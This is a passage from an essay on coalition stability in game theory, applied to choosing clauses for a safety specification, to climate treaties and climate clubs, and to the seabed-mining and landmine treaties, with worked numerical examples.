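Another approach is to let participants reopen only one clause at a time. If that clause sets a single limit, and each participant likes a limit less the further it is from their preferred level, the median preferred level is stable under simple majority rule. But a majority may still prefer to change several clauses together. In the example with three yes-or-no clauses, separate votes would pass all three and leave everyone worse off than if none had passed.

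Separate votes can produce a text that contradicts itself. Suppose a third of the participants believe that a certain kind of model is dangerous and that developers must test every dangerous model, so they conclude that developers must test this kind. Another third agree that it is dangerous but reject the general duty to test. The last third accept the duty but think this kind of model is safe. Majorities then vote that this kind of model is dangerous, that developers must test dangerous models, and that developers need not test this kind.

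One remedy is to let earlier decisions constrain later ones. Dietrich and List (2004), in *Judgment aggregation by quota rules*, found that this sequential voting ensures consistency, but that the result may depend on the order of the votes. *The Condorcet set* shows that the possible results are exactly the consistent positions that could not agree with the majority on a further issue without giving up agreement on another. A formal safety specification has to be consistent, so its drafters would need to agree on the order of the votes as well as the quota.

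### Choosing ten clauses from a list

Proportional power is harder to apply when participants can't mix the options. Suppose the hundred participants have to adopt exactly ten clauses from a longer list. Each approves some of the clauses and wants as many of these as possible in the final text. Every ten participants are entitled to one clause, so a group of forty can propose four. The group blocks a selection if its proposal would give every member more approved clauses than the selection does.

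Researchers have studied this problem as a committee election, with candidates in place of clauses. If sixty participants approve one set of ten clauses and forty approve a different ten, the core selections contain six clauses from the first set and four from the second. Choosing the ten most popular clauses would leave the forty with nothing, so they would block that selection.

It is harder to find a core selection when the groups' wishes partly overlap. The best-known method, Proportional Approval Voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives a selection 1 point for each participant's first approved clause, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. These totals grow roughly like logarithms, so maximising their sum is similar to maximising a Nash product. The method can still fail. The following case adapts an example by Becker, Greger and Peters with four groups of 25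 and eight clauses to adopt:

- Group 1 approves clauses a, b and c.
- Group 2 approves clauses a, b and d.
- Groups 3 and 4 both approve the same six other clauses.

One of the highest-scoring selections contains a, b and all six of the others, which gives groups 1 and 2 two clauses each. Together these groups are half of the participants and can propose four clauses, so they can block this selection by proposing a, b, c and d, which gives each group three. Replacing one of the six with c keeps the score equally high, and nobody blocks the resulting selection.

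Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that Thiele's method always selects from the core when there are at most seven places, and that with eight places at least one of its top-scoring selections is in the core. Peters also used a different method to show that the core is not empty when there are at most 15 candidates.

For larger problems, researchers first looked for approximations. A selection is c-approximately stable if a group needs c times its normal number of members to block it. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, proved that one fixed c works for every number of places and participants, provided that participants never object to having more candidates. Their value of 32 is too large to be useful when a hundred participants choose ten clauses, because a group would need 320 members to propose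 even one. *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (2025) reduced c to 3.651 for approval votes, so that 37 participants could propose one clause. A 2026 result reduced it to 2, or 20 participants.

Others have proved exact results for small cases. Becker, Greger and Peters showed in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (May 2026) that a core selection exists if the participants have at most seven different sets of approved candidates. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) starts from a version of the Nash solution for divisible seats and proves that a core selection exists for up to eight voters.

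Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) then settled the general question in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proving that the core is never empty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session with them, and the proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

### How payments show that a selection is stable

The proof by Becker and colleagues gives each participant an imaginary budget of 1. Participants spend some of it on the selected clauses that they approve and keep the rest in reserve. Let q be the number of participants entitled to one clause. The payments have to meet three conditions:

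- No participant pays more for any clause than they keep in reserve.
- No selected clause receives more than q in total.
- The supporters of any clause that was left out have less than q in reserve between them.

Any selection with such payments is in the core. Suppose a group wants to replace the selection with its own proposal. Let each member offer their current payment for each clause they approve that is in both, and their whole reserve for each new clause they approve. Every member gains more approved clauses than they lose, and their reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each member offers at least 1. The offers total at most q for each clause in both and less than q for each new clause. The group therefore has fewer than q members per clause in its proposal, too few to be entitled to it.

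In the example with four groups, q is 12.5. Under the selection that fails, Thiele's method corresponds to each member of groups 1 and 2 paying 1/3 for a and 1/3 for b. Each of these clauses then receives 50/3, about 16.7, which is more than q, so groups 1 and 2 overpay.

Becker and colleagues show that suitable payments always exist by choosing the clauses and the payments together. Subject to the first two conditions, their rule maximises a score called *harmonic entropy*, which is higher when participants spread their budgets evenly over more clauses. If the third condition failed for some clause, adding that clause would raise the score by at least q = n/k, where n is the number of participants and k is the number of places. Removing the least valuable clause from the enlarged selection would then lower the score by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than q. The swap would raise the score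 above its maximum, so the third condition can't fail.

The payments also make stability easy to check. It is computationally hard to decide whether an arbitrary selection is in the core, but anyone can quickly verify a list of payments. Becker and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a stable selection by swapping one clause at a time.

This result assumes that every clause uses the same share of a group's entitlement and that participants care only about how many of the clauses they approve are chosen. Real clauses can differ greatly in importance, and some may be worth having only together. Jiang and colleagues note that for some of these more general preferences, no selection does better than c = 2, so the exact core can be empty. If participants value clauses by different amounts and add up those values, *Approximate Core for Committee Selection via Multilinear Extension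 and Market Clearing* (2021) guarantees approximate stability with a factor of 9.27, though the factor applies to the members' gains rather than the size of the group. So even with proportional power, there may be no stable set of constraints when clauses depend on each other.

### Large markets

Large numbers have a different effect when people trade goods. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf showed in 1963 that as the number of traders of each type grows, the core shrinks towards the outcomes of a competitive market, which always exist under their assumptions. Myrna Wooders later found that large games have approximate cores if small groups can achieve nearly all the possible gains. Suppose, for example, that parties can gain only by forming pairs, and each pair makes 0.8. With three parties, one is left over, and an equal division gives each party 0.27, far below the 0.4 that each member of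 a pair could get. With 101 parties, 50 pairs can form, and an equal division gives each party 0.396. Everyone would then stay if leaving meant a loss of 0.004 per party. But when any majority can secure 80% of the total, the loss needed to keep everyone in becomes a larger part of each party's share as the group grows. Choosing one rule for everyone is more like this second case if majorities can impose the rule, because a small group can't provide most of the benefits by itself.

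## Climate treaties and what the others do when one country leaves

In the games so far, a coalition's payoff did not depend on how the remaining parties grouped themselves. That rarely holds for climate treaties. A country that leaves still benefits from any emissions cuts the remaining members make, so what it gains by leaving depends on whether they keep cutting. Game theorists call the effect of a coalition's actions on outsiders' payoffs an externality.

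Describing a game with externalities requires a *partition function*, which gives each coalition a payoff for every way the other parties might group themselves. In an example from Montero's *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (2021), three players get 1 each if they all act separately. If two join forces, the pair gets 0 and the outsider gets 3. All three together get 4. The grand coalition produces the most, but no two players would want to form a pair as a first step towards it.

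To assign each coalition a single stand-alone payoff, we have to assume how the outsiders will react. Different assumptions lead to different versions of the core. The *alpha core* and the *beta core* use Aumann's first and second definitions, which both assume the worst about the outsiders. The *gamma core* assumes that the outsiders split into single parties, each doing what is best for itself.

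### Three countries with shared pollution

Vohra and Ray apply their theory to three countries that can each clean up some pollution. Each unit of clean-up is worth 1 to every country, wherever it takes place, and a country that cleans up z units pays z³/3. When the countries are equal, country i's payoff is therefore

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − zᵢ³/3

Cleaning up one more unit costs a country z², where z is the amount it already cleans up. A country acting alone counts only its own benefit of 1 per unit, so it cleans up 1 unit. Two countries acting together count the benefit to both, so each cleans up √2 units, or about 1.41. If all three act together, each cleans up √3 units, or about 1.73.

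| Who acts together | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three | 3.464 each |
| Two, with one outside | 2.886 each for the pair, 3.495 for the outsider |
| Nobody | 2.667 each |

Suppose all three countries have agreed and one of them is thinking of leaving. It will clean up 1 unit after it leaves whatever the others do, so it only has to predict how much the other two will clean up.

| What the other two do | Their clean-up, each | Payoff of the country that leaves |
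|---|---|---|
| Stop altogether (alpha and beta) | 0 | 0.667 |
| Separate (gamma) | 1 | 2.667 |
| Stay together | 1.41 | 3.495 |

Staying in the agreement is worth 3.464 to each country. A country will therefore stay if it expects the other two to separate or to stop, but leave if it expects them to stay together. An unequal division can't prevent this, because each of the three countries would need 3.495 to stay, or 10.485 in total, and they have only 10.392. Vohra and Ray show that the same shortfall of just under 1% remains when the countries differ in size or technical ability, even if they can pay each other.

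Equal division is in the gamma core if the remaining countries would each act alone after a departure. A single country would get only 2.667 by leaving, and two countries leaving together would get 2.886 each.

The alpha assumption also makes the agreement stable, but it makes nearly any other division stable too, including one that leaves a country with only 0.667. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, report that the economist Karl-Göran Mäler had dismissed the core for this reason. In his model of acid rain, outsiders could pollute without limit, and every efficient outcome was in the core.

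### Would the others separate?

Like other critics of the alpha assumption, Chander and Tulkens doubted that outsiders would hurt themselves to punish a coalition. They proposed the gamma assumption, which they had already applied to acid rain in 1995. They proved that under this assumption, however many countries there are, the core is not empty if the harm from an extra unit of pollution doesn't fall too much when pollution falls. The core is also not empty if all countries value a clean environment equally.

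The proof constructs a stable agreement. All countries make the efficient cuts, and they share the total cost in proportion to how much each would benefit from one more unit of clean-up. A country with 20% of that benefit pays 20% of the cost, even if most of the cuts are made in other countries.

One objection is that the remaining countries would not want to separate. In the three-country example, the two that remain get 2.886 each if they stay together and 2.667 each if they don't. A country that knows this can leave and rely on the other two to keep cleaning up. Vohra and Ray's theory therefore predicts that two countries will cooperate while the third stays out, which falls about 11% short of what all three could achieve. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge that a departing coalition generally does better if the remaining countries form groups of their own, and that the core might be empty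 if they all united.

Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends the assumption by supposing that coalitions can freely merge or break up and that they care about where they end up. The three-country example gives this defence some support. Suppose the two remaining countries refuse to cooperate with each other until the third comes back. Each of them loses 0.22 a round while waiting, and they gain 0.58 a round if it returns. The third country loses 0.80 a round while it holds out, and it has little reason to do so, because it would be only 0.03 better off than in the full agreement if the others gave in.

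Sometimes the others would separate if one member left. Vohra and Ray also consider a cartel of three equal firms. With linear demand, we can choose units so that the cartel earns 36, or 12 for each firm. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the firm that left earns 16 and the others earn 8 each. But those two could earn 9 each by competing separately, so they split up, and the first firm also ends up with 9, less than it earned in the cartel. A firm outside a cartel benefits when the members hold back production, much as a country outside a climate agreement benefits from others' cuts. But in the climate case, the two remaining countries do better by keeping their agreement.

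### Why a treaty among ten countries may have only three members

Most work on climate treaties assumes that countries decide one by one whether to sign. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this literature's pessimistic view, that only small groups of countries ever sign, with the optimistic view based on the core.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a version that needs little mathematics. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each one that cuts its emissions brings a benefit of 1.2 to every country, including itself, at a cost of 3 to itself. A country acting alone would lose 1.8 by cutting, so without a treaty no country cuts and each gets 0. If all ten cut, each gets 12 − 3 = 9.

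The countries first decide whether to sign. Those that sign then choose together whether to cut, while the others decide individually and never cut. If k countries sign and cut, the payoffs are

- 1.2k − 3 for each member
- 1.2k for each outsider

Cutting is worthwhile for a treaty's k members only if 1.2k is more than 3, so the treaty needs at least three members. With exactly three, each member gets 0.6 and each outsider gets 3.6. No member wants to leave, because the remaining two would stop cutting and everyone would get 0. No outsider wants to join, because its payoff would fall from 3.6 to 1.8. The treaty therefore has three members, and the ten countries together get 27 out of a possible 90.

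So the treaty of three survives because the others would stop cutting if a member left, much as Chander and Tulkens assume. In a larger treaty, the others would keep cutting. If one country leaves a treaty of all ten, the other nine still get 7.8 each, and the leaver gets 10.8 instead of 9. The nine could threaten to stop cutting until it returned, but they would each give up 7.8 a round to win back 1.2. In the three-country example, the remaining members would give up much less by carrying out the same threat.

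Dealing with each other year after year doesn't help countries much. Barrett considers a rule under which a country that fails to cut emissions must then cut alone for a round while the others pause. During that round, the other nine would get only 1.2 each. They would get 9 each if they forgave the country and all started cutting again, so they would rather renegotiate. With these costs and benefits, the punishment is credible only in groups of up to three countries.

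In general, the number of members in Barrett's model is the smallest whole number above the cost of cutting divided by the benefit to each country. Treaties in the model are therefore large only when there is little to gain from them. If cutting cost 11 instead of 3, all ten countries would sign, because if one left, the other nine would no longer find it worthwhile to cut. But each would gain only 1 from the treaty.

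The number of countries in a stable treaty depends on the model, but it tends to be small. In *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002) solved the main model used in this literature and found that a stable treaty has two, three or four members whenever there are at least five countries.

### Paying countries to join

Treaty members might pay other countries to sign. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* that payments financed by the members themselves can enlarge a treaty, even to all countries, but only if there is some form of commitment.

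In the ten-country example, a country that joins loses 1.8, so the first three members would have to pay it at least that much. The new member's cuts are worth 1.2 to each of the three, or 3.6 in total, so they gain from the deal. If they paid all seven outsiders 1.8 each, everyone would cut, and the three would get 4.8 each after the payments instead of 0.6. But any one of the three could then get 10.8 by leaving, if the others kept cutting and paying, so the arrangement works only if those three have bound themselves to stay.

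### Charging countries that stay out

Another way to enlarge a treaty is to make staying out more expensive. Suppose that every outsider has to pay a penalty p. A member of the full treaty gets 9, and a country that leaves gets

9 × 1.2 − p = 10.8 − p

A member stays if the penalty p is at least 1.8. This is the cost of its own cuts minus the benefit it gets from them, so the same penalty is enough to keep a member in a treaty of any size, as long as the others would continue to cut. The penalty also deters groups from leaving. Two countries that left together would get 9.6 each without a penalty, but only 7.8 with a penalty of 1.8.

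But the members have to be able to impose this penalty. Suppose it is a tariff, and each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.2. Nine members can then impose the full 1.8, so a treaty of all ten is stable. Three members can impose only 0.6, which is not enough to make a fourth country join, so the treaty of three is stable too. The penalty therefore helps only if something else first brings nearly everyone in. Delaying the tariffs until nine countries have signed wouldn't solve this, because countries might still wait for each other to sign.

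Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, find a similar problem when countries decide one by one to make trade depend on climate action. Even in the best case, the countries may fail to coordinate on the good outcome.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus used realistic figures to estimate what such penalties might achieve. In the club he describes in *Climate Clubs* (2015), members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

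In a simplified version of his model without a club, each country acts in its own interest and sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. The average carbon price is then the efficient price times the sum of the squares of all countries' shares, which is about 12% of the efficient price.

Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%. He looked for clubs that no group of members would gain by leaving and no group of outsiders would gain by joining. No region joined when the tariff was zero. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains, and with a price of $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in, because many would rather pay the tariff than make such expensive emissions cuts.

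In his example, all other high-income countries are members and the carbon price is $25. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with a 4% tariff.

Most of that change comes from the assumption that tariffs benefit the countries that impose them. As a member, the United States gains $36.7 billion from its tariffs on non-members. Without this gain, joining would still be worth $7.4 billion to the United States.

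Nordhaus also assumes that non-members don't retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid it, though large non-members might not accept such a ban. He doesn't let members pay each other, since this could set off the same cycle of offers as in the game where any two of three parties can act.

### Treaties in the laboratory

Nobody has yet set up a full climate club, but *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a small version under less favourable assumptions. Players had to pay to penalise others, and those they penalised could retaliate.

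In the experiment, 315 students in Bologna played in groups of three for 30 rounds. Each round, a player received 12 points and either kept them or gave them to a common project. One player in each group was "large", one "medium" and one "small", and their contributions earned every member 8, 6 and 4 points respectively. A player who contributed alone always lost points, but everyone earned 18 points if all contributed and 12 if nobody did.

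In the club version, players could also choose a treaty. Those who chose it contributed if at least one other player chose it too, and they automatically fined anyone who kept their points. Each fine took 1 point from the player who imposed it and 2 points from a large target, 5 from a medium one or 8 from a small one.

| | Without a club | With a club |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contributions made | 44% | 56% |
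| Average earnings per round | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| Earnings of large players | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Earnings of small players | 15.3 | 12.8 |

The club raised contributions somewhat, though the increase was only marginally significant. But the fines and the retaliation cost more than the extra contributions were worth, and small players bore the losses. If everyone had contributed, which was an equilibrium, fines would have been unnecessary, but the groups often failed to reach that outcome. An experiment with groups of three students playing for a few euros is limited evidence about how governments behave. Still, it suggests that Nordhaus's results depend heavily on tariffs being cheap for members and on outsiders not retaliating.

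*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, compared rules for forming coalitions, and its results confirmed the pessimistic theory. Groups did much better when everyone had to take part in negotiations over a lowest common denominator, and they often came close to the best possible outcome. Because nobody can stay out under this rule, the game becomes something like pure bargaining again.

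### Kyoto, Paris and Montreal

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries. Barrett pointed out soon afterwards that, unlike the earlier treaty on the ozone layer, it contained nothing to deter countries from staying out. The United States signed the protocol but announced in 2001 that it would not ratify it.

The other countries brought the treaty into force in 2005, whereas the gamma assumption would suggest that they would give up on it. The American decision even gave some of them more power. The treaty needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so once the United States was out, Russia had a veto.

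Cooperation weakened later. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia took on no new limits for the period after 2012. So a country deciding whether to leave could expect the others to keep cooperating for some years, but probably not indefinitely.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets. Pomerleau (2020), in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*, notes that the United States could leave without penalty. The United States gave notice in November 2019, left a year later and rejoined in 2021. It gave notice again in January 2025, with effect from January 2026. The first American departure did not lead to a wave of other departures.

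This again looks more like countries staying together than separating, but it is weak evidence because a country that can set its own target has little to gain by leaving. Barrett's model predicts nearly universal membership for a treaty that requires little beyond what its members would do anyway.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case. Nearly every country is a member, and the treaty restricts trade between members and non-members. These restrictions probably contributed to its success. They gave countries a reason to join and made it harder for production to move to non-members.

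However, the underlying problem was also much easier. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. In the ten-country example, this would be like a country's own action costing it 1 and bringing it a benefit of 1.2. The difficulty was bringing in poorer countries, which Barrett says required payments. Montreal therefore shows that trade measures can be part of a successful treaty, but not that they would be enough to hold together a treaty with expensive cuts.

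### The EU's carbon border charge

The closest thing to a climate club in force today is the EU's carbon border charge. Producers outside the EU face the same carbon costs as EU producers when they sell in the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*. The charge has applied in full since January 2026, as Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM*. The EU created it to protect its producers from competitors with lower carbon costs. Importers have not paid yet. They can start buying certificates for their 2026 imports on 1 February 2027, Silva (2026) reports in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. On 1 December 2026, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the charge.

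Importers can deduct carbon prices already paid abroad. The detailed rules, which Haas (2026) describes in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, explicitly include Turkey's emissions trading system. The deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce a carbon price, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU.

That reason applies only to goods sold to the EU, though. Nordhaus concluded that such charges do little to increase participation, because most emissions don't come from making exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a charge on exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. In the ten-country example, a charge equal to a tenth of the cost of cutting emissions would cost an outsider 0.3, far below the 1.8 needed. Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all imports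 because it can be large enough to increase participation, even though it isn't based on the carbon in each product.

The charge may do more to keep the EU's own members cutting emissions, since it protects their industries from cheaper competitors abroad. That is good for the climate, but its effect on participation is less clear. Other countries pay a little more for staying out, but they can also be more confident that the EU will keep cutting without them.

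## Seabed mining and landmines, where blocs changed a treaty or left it

States negotiate many treaties by consensus, meaning a text goes forward only if no state objects. Such talks are close to a pure bargaining problem because each state has a veto. But a veto doesn't stop other states from meeting elsewhere and making their own agreement. Eight industrial states did this in the 1980s to get looser rules on seabed mining than the majority wanted, and supporters of a landmine ban did it in 1997 to get stricter rules than the main military powers would accept.

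### The seabed package of 1982

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea met from 1973 to 1982 and wrote a single convention on navigation, fishing, coastal waters and deep-sea mining. Delegates agreed not to vote until they had made every effort to reach consensus. They also treated the convention as a package, so a state could not join and opt out of the chapters it disliked. This let them trade one subject against another, which partly substituted for side payments. For example, a naval power could accept unwelcome mining rules in return for free passage through straits.

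The mining rules, in Part XI, made the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and gave a new International Seabed Authority control over access to them. A company that wanted to mine had to offer two sites of equal value, and the Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining business, the Enterprise. Companies might have to transfer technology to the Enterprise, and a ceiling on production protected countries that mined the same metals on land. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the system, and it could eventually make changes that bound even the states that had rejected them.

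Consensus failed at the end, when the United States asked for a vote in April 1982. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. President Reagan then refused to sign it because of Part XI, and West Germany and Britain didn't sign either. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the signing by the European Community* (1994), the industrialised countries considered the mining arrangements bureaucratic and extremely costly. By then 61 states had ratified the convention, all of them developing countries except Iceland, Malta and the former Yugoslavia.

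### Eight industrial states make their own arrangements

In 1980 the United States passed a law allowing it to license its own companies to mine the deep seabed, and several allies soon did the same. But a national licence was not worth much if another country could license the same area to a competitor.

In 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on how to resolve overlapping claims. The agreement, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1982), left each free to decide whether to join the convention. Two years later Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands joined these four in the *Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters* (1984). None of the eight would license an area for which a company had already applied to another of them. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) described two legal "tracks" developing side by side, one under the convention and the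 other under national laws and the arrangements between these states.

The eight countries had agreed to respect one another's claims, which none of them could secure alone. The agreement also suited the industry, because all four American mining consortia originally had foreign partners, according to *Evidence*, a collection of material on the debate over the convention. But no other country had to respect the claims, which might well have worried a bank considering a loan for a mine.

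### The 1994 agreement

According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, the UN Secretary-General began informal consultations in July 1990 about problems with Part XI that had been raised mainly by the industrialised countries. On 28 July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect, the General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement as the best way to achieve universal participation.

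The agreement formally only implements Part XI, but its terms prevail where the two conflict. Brown (1995) concluded in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI* that the agreement substantially amended the mining rules and removed the obstacle that had kept the main industrial powers out. The environmental law database Ecolex summarises several of the changes, including those to the Enterprise and the review conference.

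| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies might have to transfer it | No compulsory transfer |
| Production | Ceiling on output | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise | Could mine by itself, with funding from member states | Has to start with joint ventures |
| Review | A conference could bind states that disagreed | These provisions no longer apply |
| Most major decisions of the Authority's Council | Two thirds, three quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Two thirds, unless most members of any one of four groups object |

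The last change gave small blocs a formal veto. The Council has 36 members, but the groups for the largest consumers of the metals and the largest investors in seabed mining have only four each. Three members of the consumer group can therefore stop a decision that every other Council member supports.

By 1998 seven of the eight industrial states had joined the convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

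### Did the threat bind?

In Vohra and Ray's theory, a coalitional threat binds if it rules out the outcome the parties would otherwise choose. The seabed case seems to fit, since the industrial states stayed out under the old terms and seven of them joined under the new ones.

They had not found a profitable way to mine by themselves, however. Nobody had started commercial mining, and Russia noted in a declaration (reproduced by i-law) that experts did not expect it to start soon. But a bloc that would gain only a little by itself can still block an agreement that offers it less.

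The package was supposed to prevent this by making states that rejected the mining rules lose everything else too. This failed because outsiders could still enjoy much of the rest. In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would treat the convention's rules on navigation as existing customary law. Suppose the other chapters were worth 6 to an industrial state and the mining rules reduced that value by 2. If staying out meant getting nothing, the state would join for a net gain of 4. If it could get 5 from outside, it would join only if the reduction were less than 1.

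By 1994, the countries that had already ratified also had less to lose from a revision, because no mining was in sight and they were giving up little revenue. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had few companies to regulate and few rich members to pay for it. Mexico told the UN General Assembly that it had joined the talks because circumstances had changed fundamentally and prevented anyone from exploiting the seabed as the convention intended. Many developing countries had also become more favourable to free markets, so some of the changes to the treaty might have happened without any threat.

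A threat probably did constrain the bargaining, but it was mainly the threat to stay out of the treaty, which each large industrial state could have carried out alone. Recognizing one another's claims made staying out only a little more attractive. The case is therefore fairly weak evidence that a subcoalition has power beyond what its members have individually.

### The American order of April 2025

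On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under the 1980 law, including those for international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary a few days later.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles these applications, has since moved several of them forward. In June 2026 another firm, Deep Sea Minerals, announced that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" with the rules (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). NOAA then certified The Metals Company's application for exploration. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had not made the relevant documents public (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea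 Mining Exploration Permit*). The Metals Company expects a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December (Marine Technology News, 2026, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*). The exploration leases the government awarded in November are separate because they cover American federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

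In 1984 the United States had seven partners that respected its licences. All seven are now parties to the convention, which forbids them to recognise mining claims made outside it. How much the United States can secure alone therefore depends on how strictly they apply that rule. The Metals Company works with Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, and has tested the processing of seabed minerals in Japan. Switzerland and Japan are both parties and could make such cooperation difficult. In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked its legal and technical commission to examine whether companies with contracts from the Authority were meeting their obligations. If some of the old partners let their firms take part anyway, much of the 1984 bloc could re-form without a new agreement.

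### A landmine ban without the main military powers

The landmine ban also began in a consensus forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. Talks there in the mid-1990s produced only modest new limits on mines because the states that used mines most would not accept stricter ones, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban.

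Negotiators wrote the landmine treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. The United States, China and Russia have never joined.

The supporters of a ban had blocked the consensus outcome. They gave up the participation of the largest military powers in exchange for much stricter rules. This was worthwhile because many of the benefits did not depend on those powers. A country that clears its minefields and lays no new ones protects its own civilians whatever Russia does, whereas most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes to other countries. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines in total, and that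 the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

For years, even the large powers that had not joined the treaty mostly avoided using these mines, probably in part because the ban had made using them shameful.

### Five countries leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed to be free to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern border. They also promised to keep following the laws of war. Finland, which had been reviewing its membership since late 2024, announced on 1 April that it would prepare to leave, citing the long-term threat from Russia.

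| | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The three Baltic states coordinated closely enough to give notice on the same day. Finland and Poland acted for similar reasons but on their own timetables, and each country's parliament voted separately.

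The other members mainly expressed regret. Norway, which also borders Russia, criticised Finland's decision and stayed in the treaty. The treaty has no penalty for leaving, and many of the countries best placed to impose one are NATO allies of the five that left. The remaining 162 members have kept the ban, so a departing country had little reason to fear that the treaty would collapse.

Campaigners have since tried to stop the five from buying mines. Finland plans to acquire one million, about as many as it destroyed to comply with the treaty, according to *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026). *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) reports that campaigners against the Finnish and Polish purchases have written to the UN Secretary-General, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers.

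Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out has to stay until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. The wartime exit rule may have encouraged the other five to leave while they were still at peace.

### What changed in their stand-alone payoffs

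Since Russia had never joined the treaty, membership never protected the five from Russian mines. They had given up a weapon in return for a better reputation and a part in a wider humanitarian effort. They lost little by this as long as an invasion seemed unlikely, but the war in Ukraine made the weapon seem more valuable. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has given Russia "an asymmetric advantage", because only one side was free to use them.

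Leaving may also have become less damaging to each country's reputation because the five could leave together. Suppose mines are worth 3 to each country, and a country loses 4 in reputation if it leaves alone but only 2 if all five leave. No country would then leave alone, but each would gain 1 if they all left. The five might also have had a military reason to act together, because an attacker could avoid one country's minefields by going through its neighbour.

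If this is right, the five acted as a subcoalition. They may instead have reached the same conclusion separately, in response to the same war. The joint recommendation in March suggests that leaving together mattered, but Finland's earlier review suggests that it might have left without the others. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so the border alone was not enough to make a country leave.

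The five also had no realistic way to bargain for better terms. The treaty allows no reservations, and the states that negotiated it had already refused to make exceptions for the United States. That strictness probably helped make landmines shameful, but it meant that a member whose situation changed could only stay or leave. By contrast, the industrial states that objected to the seabed rules got specific clauses changed, and most then joined.

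### Autonomous weapons and the groups that stay

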